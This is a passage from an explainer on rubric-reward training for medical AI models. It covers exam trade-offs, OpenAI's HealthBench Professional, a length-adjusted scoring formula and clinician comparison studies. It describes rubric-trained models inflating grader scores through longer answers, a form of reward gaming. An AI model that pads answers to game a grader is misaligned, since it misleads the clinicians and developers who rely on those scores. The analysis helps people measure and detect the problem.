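| MMLU, medical subjects | 85.2 | 86.1 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

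The larger model got worse on three of the five exams, and the smaller model on one. Average exam scores hardly changed, going from 59.4 to 58.8 for the larger model and from 53.9 to 54.3 for the smaller, while HealthBench Hard scores rose by 24 and 33 points respectively. Zhu and colleagues report that the larger model's medical average rose from 51.1 to 54.5, but that average includes HealthBench Hard, which accounts for the entire increase.

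The larger model got almost 120 more questions wrong on MedXpertQA, out of roughly 2,400. That drop is too big to dismiss as luck with the questions, but it comes from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently.

Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of the smaller model with simpler rubric rewards based on yes-or-no verdicts, and all four scored below the untrained model on both MedXpertQA and PubMedQA. The full method, which also penalises wrong statements and breaks ties, recovered the loss on MedXpertQA but not on PubMedQA. One possible reason for such losses is that a checklist rewards the model for each relevant point it includes, while an exam requires it to choose the right one.

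Training on exam-like prompts did not reliably protect performance outside the rubric. About 70% of ConRub-Med's prompts come from the set Gunjal and colleagues built for their main medical run, and Lyu and colleagues describe that set as mainly exam-style. Leaked test questions can't explain much of the results. Zhu and colleagues checked their training prompts for overlap with their tests and found 12 possible duplicates, including eight in MedXpertQA and none in HealthBench Hard.

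Rubric rewards aren't the only cause of the trade-off. The 31-billion-parameter medical model described earlier lost 5.6 points on MedXpertQA while learning to imitate consultation replies, before any rubric rewards, even though its training included some multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of exam and consultation tasks recovered only 2.3 of those points. The developers did better by training separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, each with its own reward, and combining them. The combined model gained 18.9 points on HealthBench Hard and improved slightly on all four exam-style tests, so training separate models and combining them can apparently avoid the loss.

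### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, Rebecca Soskin Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians with their work. Its conversations come from physicians using ChatGPT for Clinicians, whereas models generated many of those in the original HealthBench.

According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. One physician holds the conversation, writes its rubric and rates the model's answer from 1 to 7. A second reviews the case for realism, difficulty and rubric quality, and a final stage settles any remaining doubts. At least three physicians check each example. The team reduced 15,079 candidates to 525. Of these, 256 ask for help with diagnosis or treatment, 142 with writing and documentation, and 78 with medical research.

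In about a third of the conversations, physicians were trying to make the model fail. The team also included difficult conversations at about 3.5 times their natural rate. A score of 45 therefore doesn't mean a model mishandles more than half of ordinary requests.

The test has a more careful human baseline than the original HealthBench. Physicians answered tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access but could not use AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the scores at release.

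| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The lead over physicians varies widely by task. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 64.1 on writing and documentation, about twice the physicians' 32.1, but only 51.0 against 42.7 on diagnosis and treatment. OpenMFM reports no significant difference between the model and physicians on difficult conversations in which nobody was trying to trick the model.

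Becker's Physician Leadership points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. GPT-5.4 both graded the answers and was one of the models tested. However, physicians judged difficulty from the answers of OpenAI's models, so the test contains disproportionately many conversations that those models handle badly, which probably puts OpenAI at a disadvantage.

HealthBench Professional has new prompts that are more realistic than HealthBench's, but it scores responses in a similar way. Physicians write criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model applies them. A policy that learned from HealthBench-style rubrics to mention everything could therefore also score well on HealthBench Professional, unless the scoring accounts for length.

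### Correcting for length

HealthBench Professional does take it into account. If $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is:

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000), \qquad c = 0.0000294$$

An answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains a little if it is shorter than that. This adjustment roughly cancels the points that answers gain from being longer. When OpenAI switched its models from low to medium verbosity, answers grew by about 1,300 characters and scores rose by 3.9 points, of which the adjustment removes 3.8.

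For HealthBench Hard, OpenAI uses a higher penalty of 3.92 points per 500 characters. The 10,900-character reply to "My baby has a fever" would lose 70 points at this rate, compared with 26 at the lower rate.

This matters especially for rubric-trained models, because their answers tend to get longer during training. The table shows scores from a late-2026 comparison in which the models answered without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-5 mini graded the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

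| Model | Professional | Professional, adjusted | Hard | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| 31-billion-parameter model, before medical training | 37.9 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| The same model after training | 50.2 | 43.1 | 41.9 | 25.3 |

The trained 31-billion-parameter model beats both commercial models on HealthBench Hard before scores are adjusted for answer length, but falls well behind them afterward. The adjustment reduces the gain from training from 18.9 points to 6.8 on HealthBench Hard, and from 12.3 to 8.9 on HealthBench Professional. The model still improved, but nearly two thirds of its apparent improvement on HealthBench Hard was associated with longer answers.

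The adjustment can also change which training method scores higher. When the same developers compared explicit and implicit aggregation, it reversed the ranking on both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Professional, explicit aggregation led by 4.2 points before the adjustment and trailed by 8.9 after it.

However, length is a crude measure of wasted words. The length adjustment penalizes a sentence telling a parent to go to hospital as much as an irrelevant one of the same length, and some documents that clinicians ask for need more than 2,000 characters. The adjustment also doesn't detect a short answer that is wrong in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

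### Comparisons by clinicians

The most direct evidence would come from clinicians or patients blindly comparing the same model's answers before and after rubric training. Few of the studies covered here include such a comparison. The two clearest examples tested Google's Gemini models, trained to conduct whole consultations. Physicians preferred the trained ResidencyRL model in 87.6% of 97 pairs, and a panel of psychiatrists gave the trained intake model the higher total score in 46 of 60. The psychiatric study had so few pairs that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 86%, though even 65% would be a clear majority.

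These are good results, and they don't depend on the automatic grader. But most of the ResidencyRL researchers work at Google, and Schmidgall co-wrote both papers, so no independent group has confirmed the findings yet. Both projects also applied one general rubric, adapted largely from established clinical scales, to every consultation and penalised conversations that ran too long. The results provide little evidence about policies trained on a separate checklist for each question, and those policies have shown the largest increases in answer length.

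In the second kind of study, clinicians mostly checked the rubric criteria and how they were applied. Two experts in Zhu and colleagues' study rated the criteria but not the answers. The physician in Wang and colleagues' study judged whether criteria were clinically meaningful and whether answers met them. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to compare a policy's answers with the original model's without the rubric. Clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study compared a psychiatric model's output before and after training, but that output consisted of explanations of multiple-choice answers.

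Blinding would be difficult in such a study. If training has tripled the length of the answers, a physician who reads a few pairs will guess which model is which. Researchers could prompt both versions to write answers of the same length, but this would hide one of the main effects of the training. It would probably be better to run the comparison with and without this length constraint, and to count dangerous errors separately from preferences.

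Patients have had even less input, since neither of Google's comparisons involved real patients. A parent might prefer a short answer that a physician would mark down as incomplete, or be reassured by a long answer that is partly wrong.

### Why a frontier model's score proves little about rubrics

Commercial models now do well on health tests, but this isn't clear evidence that rubric rewards work. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes physicians reviewing more than 700,000 sample responses, and explains that their feedback becomes rubrics that help researchers measure the quality of answers. It doesn't mention using those rubrics as rewards in training.

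Even if OpenAI does use these rubrics as rewards, a high score could have many other causes, including better training data, imitation of physicians' answers, or a larger model. Some causes involve no training. According to OpenMFM, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to extra high added 5.6 to 7.3 points on HealthBench Professional. Running it in ChatGPT for Clinicians added 11 points, about as much as the 31-billion-parameter model gained on the same test from all its medical training.

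Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports OpenAI's finding that physicians rated 99.6% of a set of responses safe and accurate. These ratings of a finished product can't show what a particular training stage contributed without ratings of the same model from before that stage. To show that rubric rewards caused an improvement, a developer would have to publish results from just before and just after the rubric stage, with the instructions, tools and reasoning effort unchanged.
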